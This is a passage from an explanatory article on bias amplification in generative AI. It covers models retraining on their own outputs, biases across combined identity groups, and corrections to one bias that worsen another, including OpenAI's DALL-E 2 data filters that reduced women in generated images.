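Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks, starting with classifying small pictures into ten categories. Half of the pictures showed dogs. The first classifier learned from 50,000 pictures, and each of 90 rounds added 5,000 more. The share of pictures labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset kept growing. When they held each training set at 50,000 pictures, the bias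 grew more.

The next task used photographs of activities such as cooking, from one of the datasets in which Zhao and colleagues first measured bias amplification. In activities where 60% to 80% of the labels were women, the average was 70%. Before any feedback, the first model predicted women 90% of the time for these activities. After 16 rounds, it was 97% with 80% model-labelled data and 95% with 50%. Models also predicted men more often for activities that already leaned toward men.

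Most of the 27-point rise therefore came from the first model, although the odds more than tripled during the loop, from 9:1 to about 32:1. The bound was uninformative here because, with an initial error of 20 points, it allows a share of women above 100%.

In the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences from a collection that included toxic ones, and its completions made up 80% of the new data. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, with beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall.

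| | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions, first model | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions, after 13 rounds | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, first model | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Quotation marks per completion, after 13 rounds | 0.6 | 5.7 |

The quotation marks are a sign of repetitive text, and their number grew beyond the theoretical bound under beam search. Training the model five times as long on the same data, so that it nearly memorised the data, cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text. A stable loop can still differ from human writing in toxicity, since 23% of the original completions were toxic.

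### Retraining a language model on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, 2026) tested whether gender bias would grow in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In each of five later rounds, the model received the opening of every biography, wrote the rest, and trained on the results. The researchers then asked it to choose between two professions for real biographies and measured the typical gap between its accuracy on men and on women.

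The gap rose from 13.2 points to 19.4. In a control that kept training on human biographies, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the rise. The model became much better at recognising female nurses than male ones.

The growth was less regular in other versions. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap reached 18.8 points in the second round and then fell to 13.5. By then the model scored 24.6% on a four-option general knowledge test, about what guessing would give, so the gap probably shrank because the model was failing, not because it had become less biased. When every round restarted from an earlier model and only the generated text changed, most of the increase came in the first round or two.

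Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general ability declines. The evidence for this order is weak, since the knowledge score also fell from 42.1% to 34.6% in the control trained only on human data. Their bias measure is the gap in how well the model recognises men and women in a profession, not in how often it writes about them.

### Replacing real pictures with generated ones

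Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested the first round of training on generated images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate an image for each caption in a dataset of about 2.8 million image-text pairs. They then replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the real images with generated ones and trained an OpenCLIP model on each mixture.

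Bias did not change in a consistent direction. As the share of generated pictures grew, the models' ability to find the right picture for a caption differed more between age groups and less between men and women. The gap between lighter and darker skin tones stayed the same. About half of the results showed no clear trend.

The team also trained two models that write captions. They measured how much more easily a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from a model's captions than from human ones, after masking words that reveal it. As the share of generated training data rose from 0% to 100%, this score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one model but started and ended at 2.2 for the other. Neither model showed a steady trend for gender.

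Chen and colleagues suggest that the original pictures were already about as skewed as the generated ones, so replacing some with the other would change little. In a labelled part of the dataset, 3,166 pictures showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tends to blur faces in pictures of several people, and a model can't learn much about gender or age from a blurred face. That would reduce some biases by accident, and the effect could disappear as generators improve. Stereotyped pictures of particular cultures could instead increase bias. The study doesn't measure how much each of these factors contributed.

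The prompts are another likely reason. Every picture was generated from a real caption, and Seshadri and colleagues had found much less amplification with captions than with short prompts. Short prompts like those people type could therefore have produced more skewed training data.

Running the loop for longer didn't produce a consistent result either. In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) mixed original and generated pictures for up to ten generations, retraining the generator each time. They kept at most three generations' worth of generated pictures and measured how unequally image classifiers treated subgroups.

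On coloured digits, most of these gaps changed little, even when the original colours were unevenly distributed. On small photographs, classifiers trained from scratch became less unequal on two measures, though one of these classifiers lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Classifiers pretrained on another dataset more often became both less accurate and more unequal. The generator for these photographs was poor, with FID error scores above 200, so some of the changes may be due to low image quality rather than bias in the images.

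The researchers propose that each generation multiplies bias by a factor A, so bias grows if A is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In their formula, biased data, low-quality images and unbalanced generation raise A, while a classifier's capacity to resist bias lowers it. They call this a conjecture and didn't estimate the terms, so the formula can't yet predict which training loops will amplify bias.

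### When models pass descriptions to each other

Bias can also drift without retraining, when one model's output becomes another's prompt. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used the model LLaVA-NeXT to describe the activity or emotion of the person in each photograph, in at most 50 to 60 words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then drew a new picture from the description. The photographs came from PHASE, a set of everyday scenes, and RAF-DB, a set of faces. Each photograph went through this loop once, because further rounds had changed little in smaller tests.

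| Perceived group | Original photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Women, dance and music (PHASE) | 23% | 66% |
| Women, sports (PHASE) | 9% | 20% |
| Women, anger (PHASE) | 14% | 57% |
| Women, happiness (PHASE) | 50% | 77% |
| Women, happiness (RAF-DB) | 59% | 92% |
| Asian people, happiness (RAF-DB) | 16% | 0.7% |
| People aged 40 or over, happiness (RAF-DB) | 25% | 8% |

The sports, anger and PHASE happiness figures are calculated from the study's counts of men and women. The study's text gives the RAF-DB happiness percentages for both datasets, which does not match those counts.

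Only some of these changes are amplification. The loop increased women's majority among happy faces in RAF-DB, but it reversed the gender skew for dance and anger and weakened it for sports. The descriptions mostly used words such as "person", which removed the subject's gender and left the image generator to supply one. Dogan and colleagues also found that the describing model attended to hair and background when naming emotions. This explains the gender drift less well than the neutral wording does, because the descriptions rarely mentioned gender.

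LLaVA-NeXT also labelled the generated pictures, while the original pictures' labels came with the datasets. Differences in labelling could explain some of the smaller shifts, especially in ethnicity, but probably not a rise in women's share from 14% to 57%.

Bias also moved in both directions in a text-only loop. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, repeatedly fed a small language model's instructions back to it as prompts. After three generations, the share of instructions with a strong gender association had risen from 8% to 11% in the least biased set and fallen from 27% to 20% in the most biased one. They conclude that the model moves every set toward its own level of 11% to 13%, though the most biased set was still well above that. A measure based on stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs instead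 rose from 20% to 34% in the least biased set and hardly changed in the most biased one.

### What decides whether a loop amplifies?

Fresh human data limit how much error can build up, but the amount added in each round depends on how the model generates its outputs. Beam search and strong guidance can make outputs less faithful to the training data. Detailed prompts can make them more faithful by leaving less for the model to fill in. This helps explain why images generated from real captions had mixed effects in Chen and colleagues' study, while descriptions that didn't mention gender led to large shifts in Dogan and colleagues' study.

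How training on generated data changes a bias depends on the model's own bias. After preference training, OLMo's stories featured women more often than men in most occupations, although its training text was skewed toward men. Adding these stories to that text would at first reduce the overall skew toward men. If the cycle of generating stories and training on them continued long enough with little human data, it could create a skew toward women.

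If generated examples made up a steady 24% of new data, Taori and Hashimoto's bound would be only about 1.3δ. The real web is harder to bound because the 24% describes all pages, and the share among new pages is probably higher, since the overall share is still rising. People also choose what to ask a generator for and which results to post, so the inputs don't stay fixed as the theorem requires.

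## What happens when several biases act at once?

When several biases act at once, people who belong to more than one underrepresented group can nearly vanish from a model's outputs, even if each bias looks moderate on its own. This can happen without the biases affecting each other.

Separate percentages for gender and age can't reveal how the two biases interact. Suppose a model draws 100 people, half of them women and half of them young. It could have drawn 25 people of each combination, or 50 young women and 50 older men. Both sets have even gender and age splits, but the second has no older women. Only the percentages for each combination, called joint shares, reveal that gap.

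### How a joint minority shrinks

Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in a dataset, people over 50 are also 25%, and the two attributes are independent. Women over 50 are then 25% of 25%, or 6.25%, of the engineers. Suppose a step in training or sampling then squares the odds for each attribute, as guidance at w = 2 does in the simplest case. The odds go from 1:3 to 1:9, and each minority falls to 10%. If the attributes are still independent, women over 50 fall to 10% of 10%, or 1%.

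Each minority has shrunk to 40% of its former size, but older women, who belong to both, have shrunk to 16% of theirs. With a third independent attribute of the same kind, the share of people in all three minorities would fall from about 1.6% to 0.1%.

The answer changes if the attributes are correlated. One way to extend the calculation is to square the share of each of the four combinations, then rescale the squares to add up to 100%. This gives the same 1% when the attributes are independent.

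| Women over 50, as a share of women engineers | Older women, before → after | All women, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the minorities overlap more than by chance) | 10% → 2.4% | 25% → 7.8% |
| 25% (independent) | 6.25% → 1% | 25% → 10% |
| 10% (they overlap less than by chance) | 2.5% → 0.17% | 25% → 13.6% |

In the bottom row, the share of all women falls least, so this case would look mildest in an audit of gender alone, but older women become 15 times rarer. Squaring the shares also strengthens the link between the attributes. If a step squared the odds for each attribute but left the link unchanged, older women would end at 2.1% in the top row and 0.3% in the bottom row.

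### Adding up or interacting

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. One of her examples was a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before then. Crenshaw argued that the experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

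*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* distinguishes two accounts of how biases combine. In the additive account, disadvantages accumulate across a person's identities. In the interactive account, the identities combine to produce effects beyond that accumulation. Most AI research is closer to the additive account, but the paper follows the interactive one.

For a model's outputs, the additive account predicts that a combined group's score will be the sum of the separate effects. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measure the departure from that prediction:

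Δ(a, b) = average for people with both a and b − (overall average + shift for a + shift for b)

The shift for an attribute is the average for everyone who has it minus the overall average. If Δ is zero, the two attributes don't interact.

Suppose a language model rates women three points higher than men for anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus for depression. If these effects add, a Muslim woman gets both increases relative to a Hindu man. She is then five points from him on a graph of the two ratings, farther than either effect alone would put her. The two biases haven't interacted, but many audits would call this an intersectional bias because they look for groups that fare worse than each of the groups they combine.

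Rahul and colleagues tested how often this usual criterion goes wrong. They built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and checked 738 pairs of identities in each. The usual criterion reported an average of 66.1 interactions per dataset, while a test based on Δ reported 0.09. When they planted real interactions, the Δ test found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the usual criterion, even after they corrected its statistics. The usual criterion can miss an interaction when the separate effects nearly cancel. However, rounding answers to a questionnaire scale creates small interactions, and the Δ test then raised a false alarm in 20% of the datasets.

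Independent effects on shares of a population multiply rather than add, so the fall from 6.25% to 1% is exactly what two biases would produce without interacting. Biases can cause a severe joint loss without interacting, and when they do interact, the effect of the interaction can be small.

### Amplification for combinations

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, extended two earlier measures of bias amplification to combinations of attributes. They studied classifiers. Their paper follows up on a different team's 2017 study, which introduced the term. One of their datasets, imSitu, shows why combinations matter. Pictures of people unloading things show mostly men, and so do indoor pictures, but pictures of people unloading things indoors show mostly women, often with laundry or dishes.

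For a combination of attributes m and a group g, they calculate the group's share of the pictures that contain the combination. Their measure is the average of:

| share of g in the predictions − share of g in training |

Like the 2017 measure, this one covers only groups with more than an even share of the training data. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. A directional version also accounts for base rates.

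The first test of the measure used images of handwritten digits, divided into two arbitrary groups. Some corner pixels were turned white so that each white corner alone was equally common in both groups, but some combinations were not. Images with one pair of white corners belonged to the same group 80% of the time in the training data, and the network predicted that group for them 92% of the time. For another pair, the share rose from 80% to 99%. Single-attribute measures missed this amplification and gave a score of zero.

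The researchers then balanced three photo collections so that each attribute on its own was about equally common in every group. The groups were men and women in COCO and imSitu, and hair colours in CelebA. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Single attributes, ignoring sign | All combinations, ignoring sign | All combinations, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5.5 | 21.9 | −16.3 |
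| imSitu | 1.3 | 9.4 | −2.4 |
| CelebA | 27.4 | 23.1 | −8.4 |

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang conclude that combinations of attributes produce more amplification than single attributes. Combinations did change more in COCO and imSitu, but many of these changes were de-amplification. The right-hand column is negative for all three datasets, so on average the classifiers weakened the skews of combinations.

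Chance could explain some of the distortion, because combinations are rarer than single attributes. If a combination appears in only five test pictures, an unbiased model's split would differ from 50–50 by about 19 points on average. When the measure ignores the direction of these differences, all of this noise looks like bias.

The researchers defend ignoring the sign because a decrease can also be harmful. Women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu, for example, and a model that lowered their share could erase them from that activity. But *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025), a later paper on image captions, criticises the directional version because it can't distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease.

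A low score for single attributes doesn't guarantee a low score for combinations. One way of rebalancing COCO kept the single-attribute score close to zero but raised the average change for combinations from 14.5 points to 17.2.

### Two planted biases in one generator

Roos and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of handwritten digits that contained two biases. They split the background of each picture into a left and a right half, and gave every digit its own usual colour for each half. The left half had its usual colour in 90% of the training pictures, and the right half in 70%. They then varied the sampling settings.

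As with a single colour, both biases rose with the number of sampling steps and the amount of added noise. Depending on the settings, the usual colour appeared on the left in roughly 84% to 94% of the generated pictures, and on the right in roughly 62% to 74%.

This doesn't show that one bias affected the other, since the settings could have changed each one separately. Roos and colleagues report the two colours separately, but the share of pictures in which neither half has its usual colour would be more informative. If the colours were independent, that share would be 3% in the training pictures, and in the outputs it would range from about 6% at the weakest settings to 1.6% at the strongest. A different share would be evidence of an interaction.

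A second version of the experiment planted the left colour at 99% and the right one at 90%. The 90% colour appeared in roughly 86% to 94% of the pictures, much like the 90% colour in the first version, although its partner was far stronger. This suggests that the partner's strength made little difference, but the comparison is loose because the two 90% colours were on different sides of the picture. A better test would plant one bias at a fixed level and vary only the other.

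### Combined groups in generated images

Ghosh and Caliskan published an early study of groups defined by more than one trait in 2023. According to Balestri's summary, Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled its pictures of light-skinned Western men and least resembled those of non-binary or non-Western people. The study also found that the model sexualised women from some non-Western regions. Its measure of resemblance doesn't show how often each group appeared.

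Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, measured how often each combination of gender, race and age appeared in generated faces. They generated 56,000 faces with eight open models, four Western and four Chinese. Some prompts asked for a portrait of "a person", and others added one of six emotions. Young Black women made up an average of 1.3% of the faces, about a quarter of what the researchers would expect from an unbiased generator.

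They argue that audits of single attributes miss this near-erasure. Whether an audit misses it depends on how common each attribute is in the model's output. If half of a model's faces were women, 85% were young and 3% were Black, about 1.3% would be young Black women if the three attributes were independent. In that case, an audit of race alone would already have flagged the low share of Black faces.

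The emotion prompts are clearer evidence of an interaction, because adding one word changed the faces along several axes at once. Negative emotions such as sadness and fear shifted the faces towards White, middle-aged men. A set of classifiers rated 3.4% of faces as unattractive when the prompt had no emotion and 46% when it included "disgusted". But a disgusted expression could lower the rating of any face, so this increase may not reflect a change in who the models drew.

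In Balestri's audit of two commercial generators, gender and skin tone seemed to be linked, but a general link is doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which drew mostly women, gave people darker skin than GPT Image 1.5, which drew mostly men. Other differences between the two systems could explain this, and Balestri notes that blush and other make-up on the women may have affected the skin measurements. Within GPT Image 1.5, skin tone hardly changed even when the prompt's wording reversed the gender skew.

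Correcting bias in one attribute can leave most of the combined bias across several attributes in place. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) measure the largest gap between a model's outputs and a reference population across a chosen set of groups. They used FairDiffusion to balance only gender, which reduced Stable Diffusion's gender gap from 1.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2. The gap for gender, age and race together fell only from 1.89 to 1.32.

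### Combined groups in language models

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) analysed 500,000 stories written by five language models from 2023. The prompts didn't mention race or gender, so the researchers inferred them from first names and from words such as "she". Some prompts asked for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. The table gives counts for four common names in those stories.

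| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling roles per star role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |

Whether two biases interact can depend on the scale. Sarah and John, which mostly belong to White people in US records, have almost the same ratio, while Juan's ratio is five times Maria's. On this scale, gender seems to matter much more for the Latino names, which would be an interaction. In percentage points, the difference almost disappears. Sarah was the star in 65% of these appearances and John in 64%, compared with 2.6% for Maria and 0.5% for Juan, so the gender gap is about one point for the White names and two for the Latino ones. Juan's ratio is also based on only 12 appearances as a star, and four names can't represent whole groups.

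Newer audits disagree about whether the combined effect of several biases is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) examined how language models explain science and technology to students with different profiles. It reports that attributes such as caste, income and college interact to produce larger gaps than the sum of their separate effects. College and income together shifted the reading level of the explanations by 1.15 school grades. This shift is evidence of an interaction only if it exceeds the sum of the separate shifts for college and income.

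*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found the opposite pattern when models answered survey questions as people with two given identities. The error for a pair was typically 0.59 times the sum of the errors for the two identities separately. Part of this shortfall probably arises because the sum counts any mistake the model makes about everyone twice. If that were the only mistake, the ratio would be 0.5 even with no interaction.

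In the most careful test, Rahul and colleagues created 10,000 fictional Indian people with six identity attributes that varied almost independently, and had 13 open models answer 82 questionnaire items about each person. On average, only 3.0% of the 738 pairs showed an interaction, compared with 7.1% under the usual criterion. In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed only the identities of the same fictional person, they also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 models. Rewording the prompt left the interacting pairs much the same but changed the direction of the effects. The study measured which traits the models attributed to people, so an interaction isn't necessarily harmful.

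The differences between combined groups in that test were therefore additive, with a few exceptions. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a possible exception in another setting, where one version of Gemini marked down only Black men among applicants for a human resources job. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons in the study.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compared language models' decisions before and after adding a second identity to a description. In one task about gender, adding "Black" corrected 44% of the decisions Claude 3.5 had previously gotten wrong but reversed 34% of those it had gotten right.

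### Why rare groups are hard to measure

The groups that matter most here are often the hardest to count. If a group's true share is 1%, a set of 1,000 pictures will contain about 10 of its members, give or take three. The number of pictures needed for a relative standard error r is:

n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

Estimating a group's share with a standard error of one tenth of that share takes 300 pictures if the true share is 25%, and 9,900 if it is 1%. Even a group that never appears in the sample may not be entirely absent from the model's output. In Balestri's audit, none of Gemini's 1,600 pictures showed a person labelled as Black, but the true share could still be almost 0.2%.

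Labelling errors add up across attributes. Wei and colleagues used a classifier that was 97% accurate for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age on real photographs. If its errors were independent, all three labels would be right for only 64% of faces. Mislabelling members of the majority inflates the count of any minority they are assigned to, which matters most for the smallest groups. If a group makes up 1% of faces and a classifier wrongly adds 1% of everyone else to it, its measured share almost doubles.

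Classifiers may also work worst on the groups an audit is meant to detect. Balestri cites a 2018 study in which commercial systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong more than 30% of the time but were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men. One response is to merge categories. Wei and colleagues combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" because both their classifier and human raters often confused them. This made the counts more reliable, but the audit could no longer measure the three groups separately.

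The number of groups also grows quickly as attributes are combined. Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes can define more than 7 billion groups, so a complete audit would need billions of pictures. Their measure lets researchers choose how finely to divide people. Finer divisions can never lower the largest gap, so a higher score isn't by itself evidence of an interaction. Testing many groups also produces false positives. With 738 tests and a 5% error rate for each, about 37 would look significant by chance.

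Sometimes a model includes a group so rarely that researchers can't study how it portrays that group. Shieh and colleagues could not analyse non-binary characters by race, because the models gave almost none of them names strongly associated with any race except White.

Researchers can collect as many examples of a rare combination of identities as they need by naming those identities in the prompt, as Rahul and colleagues did. But this only tests how a model treats people whose identities it has been given. A model could treat older Black women fairly in that test and still almost never include them when the prompt doesn't specify identities.

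## Why can correcting one bias worsen another?

Correcting one bias can worsen another when groups differ on both. Suppose a generator's pictures of ethnic group A are 50% women and its pictures of group B are 10% women. If it shows only group A, its gender split is even. If someone then makes it show both groups equally, the share of women falls from 50% to 30%, although the model draws each group exactly as before. If a is the share of pictures that show group A:

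share of women = 0.5a + 0.1(1 − a)

The same correction can also help. If the generator had shown group B in 90% of its pictures, the share of women would have been 14%, and showing both groups equally would have raised it to 30%. The side effect therefore depends on the model's original mix of groups as well as on how the groups differ.

### Testing for side effects with changed prompts

*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* tests for this effect in real image generators. Its tool, BiasConnect, starts with a plain prompt such as "A photo of a nurse" and changes one attribute at a time. Changing gender gives two prompts, one for a male nurse and one for a female nurse, and changing ethnicity gives six. The generator makes 48 pictures for each prompt. MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model, then answers multiple-choice questions about each picture. The questions cover eight bias axes: gender, age, ethnicity,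 body type, clothing, emotion, disability and whether the setting is indoors.

To simulate a correction for ethnicity, BiasConnect pools the pictures from the six ethnicity prompts and checks the gender split of the pool. The effect of correcting axis x on axis y is the Intersectional Sensitivity:

IS(x → y) = (bias on y before) − (bias on y after correcting x)

Here bias is the distance from a target distribution, equal shares by default, scaled so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a complete skew. For gender, this is the number of percentage points from an even split, divided by 50. The score is positive if correcting x also improved y and negative if it made y worse. In the mixing example, gender bias rises from 0 to 0.4, so the score is −0.40.

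One generator had the same score for pictures of athletes. It drew South Asian athletes mostly as men, so showing every ethnicity equally moved the gender split 20 points further from even. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, varying librarians' clothes improved the mix of emotions, with a score of +0.31. *Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that librarians in informal clothes looked happy and those in formal clothes looked serious.

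BiasConnect collects the scores in a matrix, with a row for each corrected axis and a column for each affected one. The matrix need not be symmetric, because correcting ethnicity can disturb the gender split even if correcting gender has no effect on ethnicity.

The researchers also used ITI-GEN, an existing debiasing method, to correct Stable Diffusion 1.4 directly. They corrected each of the eight axes separately for 26 occupations. The corrections usually reduced the bias they targeted, but 29.4% of the scores were negative.

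The 29.4% figure counts negative scores of any size, and many could be due to chance. With 48 pictures, an even gender split has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Even if the corrections had no effect on other axes, chance could make up to half of the scores negative. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often corrections cause real harm. The earlier version of BiasConnect guarded against this by keeping only pairs of axes with a very strong statistical link (p below 0.0001).

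### How much the scores depend on labels and targets

Labelling errors change the scores by more than the error rate. Randomly replacing 5% of MiniGPT-v2's answers with wrong ones changed the scores by 10%, and replacing 10% changed them by 17.3%. Each error removes a picture from one category and adds it to another, so it changes two counts. The number of pictures mattered less. Removing 8 of the 48 pictures changed the scores by 10.5%, and removing 32 changed them by 31.3%.

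The choice of target matters even more, because it can reverse a score's sign. When the image generator Kandinsky drew computer programmers, correcting clothing had a score of +0.88 for its effect on clothing itself if the target was an equal mix of formal and informal clothes. The score was −0.79 if the target was the mix found in 48 pictures from Google Images. Most of the programmers in those pictures wore informal clothes, so correcting the generator to an equal mix moved it away from that target.

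Equal shares are also a strange target for some axes. The disability axis has four values: fit, blind, wearing a hearing aid and using a wheelchair. Equal shares would make three quarters of the people disabled, and a correction that moved a model away from this target would count as harmful.

### Choosing what to correct first

The same paper proposes InterMit, a method that uses the matrix to decide which axis to correct. A user chooses the axes that matter, sets a target for each and gives them priorities that add up to 1. The overall bias is the average across those axes, weighted by priority. For every axis it could correct, InterMit calculates the weighted sum of the expected improvements:

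expected benefit of correcting x = Σ (priority of y) × IS(x → y)

It corrects the axis with the highest total, makes new pictures, and repeats the process until the overall bias falls below 0.35.

In one example, the user gave equal priority to body type, setting and clothing. Two corrections reduced the overall bias from 0.98 to 0.50 and then to 0.19. A third correction, for clothing, was unnecessary because putting people in different settings also changed their clothes.

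In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with random sets of two to five axes, InterMit left an average bias of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. It made an average of 2.38 corrections, compared with 3.15 for ITI-GEN. A recognisable person appeared in 99% of InterMit's pictures and 92.8% of ITI-GEN's.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right axis, because InterMit rewrote prompts to correct bias, while ITI-GEN used its own technique, which works poorly with more than three axes. A fairer test would use the same technique for both and change only the order of the corrections. InterMit can also run out of axes to correct while bias remains. For pictures of chefs, it corrected both of the chosen axes, emotion and disability, and the remaining bias was still 0.69.

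### When a classifier loses one of its shortcuts

Experiments on classifiers show another way a correction can backfire. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studies shortcuts, clues that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. It introduces the UrbanCars dataset, in which a classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a background that matches their type, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

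An ordinary classifier was 97.6% accurate on pictures like those in training. The researchers then measured how much accuracy it lost when one or both clues were misleading. They repeated the test with several correction methods, including one that balances the training data by discarding pictures from the larger groups.

| Clues balanced in training | Loss with a misleading background | Loss with a misleading object | Loss with both |
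|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Background only | None | 36.4 points | 35.8 points |
| Object only | 60.2 points | None | 62.4 points |
| Both | 4.7 points | 0.3 points | 6.3 points |

Balancing one clue made the classifier much worse on pictures where the other was misleading. Four methods that received labels for only one clue all had this problem, and the loss for the other clue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Balancing both clues avoided the problem but discarded so much data that ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%.

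Li and colleagues conclude that removing one shortcut makes a classifier rely more on another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows mathematically that the same pattern can appear even if reliance on the other shortcut stays the same. In Alavi's simplified model, each clue casts a vote with a fixed weight. Suppose the car's shape has a weight of 3, the background 4 and the object 2. With a misleading background and a helpful object, the total is:

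3 − 4 + 2 = 1

The total is above zero, so the classifier gets the car right. If a correction removes the object's vote, the total falls to −1 and the classifier gets the car wrong, because the background has the same weight but the object no longer helps offset it.

More generally, let M be the total for a group of pictures, and let s be the weight of a clue that helps on those pictures. Removing that clue turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when:

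0 < M ≤ s

Correcting one bias still helps in the worst case, when both the background and the object are misleading. The total is then −3, and removing the object's vote raises it to −1. The UrbanCars results fit this prediction, because the loss with two misleading clues shrank in all eight tests that corrected only one clue. Whether a partial correction helped therefore depends on which pictures one checks.

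The model also implies that some partial corrections are enough. In this example, removing the background's vote leaves the shape with a weight of 3 and the object with 2, so the shape always determines the result.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds, in which the background and a watermark were both clues to the type of bird. Randomizing the background during training lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. But accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and it reached 98.2% when both clues were randomized. The weights may interact less simply in other networks. In tests on transformers, *MiMu* (2025) found that a strong and a weak shortcut together often gave results between those for each one alone, but it did not establish why.

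Web data contain shortcuts of this kind. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a watermark to test pictures raised a classifier's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. The gain was 36 points for a classifier trained on pictures with altered textures, a common way to reduce reliance on texture. This is weak evidence that the training increased reliance on the watermark, because ImageNet has 50 test pictures per category and the six-point difference is only three pictures. The evidence that the shortcut exists is much stronger. LAION also contains watermarked cartons, and the watermark raised the accuracy of CLIP models on cartons by 12 to 16 points.

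To address this, Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble. It keeps one shared network but trains a separate final layer for each shortcut, using pictures in which that shortcut has been changed. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the final layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 96.7%. The method works only for shortcuts developers already know about.

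These experiments only partly apply to generators, because a prompt for "an engineer" has no correct gender. But two skews in a generator can similarly offset each other. If generators both exaggerate stereotypes and favor men, as the audit of 13 commercial systems suggested, correcting only the skew toward men could make pictures of nurses skew even more toward women.

### A safety filter that removed women

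Corrections for something other than bias can also change who appears in generated images. Before OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. To check the filters, it trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data generated more men than women, while the version trained on the filtered data generated almost only men.

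OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* traces the change to the filters, which had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves may have been biased. OpenAI had also set the filters to remove anything doubtful, so they discarded about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless.

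The overall change in the captions is too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common, the filters would have changed their ratio from 1:1 to 0.86:0.94, or about 48% "woman" and 52% "man". The filters may have removed a larger share of the female CEOs, or guidance may have magnified a small change.

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats are then two thirds of what remains, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected subject, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered dataset. The weight of each picture was:

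weight = P(full dataset | picture) / P(filtered dataset | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI used a simple classifier because a powerful one might have learned to reproduce the filters exactly.

With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original levels, and the retrained model's pictures were closer to the unfiltered model's. The weights corrected only the imbalance the filters introduced, so any skew in the full dataset remained.

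For the next model, OpenAI made the filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Loosening the filters addresses the cause more directly, but it lets through more sexual or violent material, which OpenAI relies on other safeguards to block.

### When a correction reaches the wrong prompts

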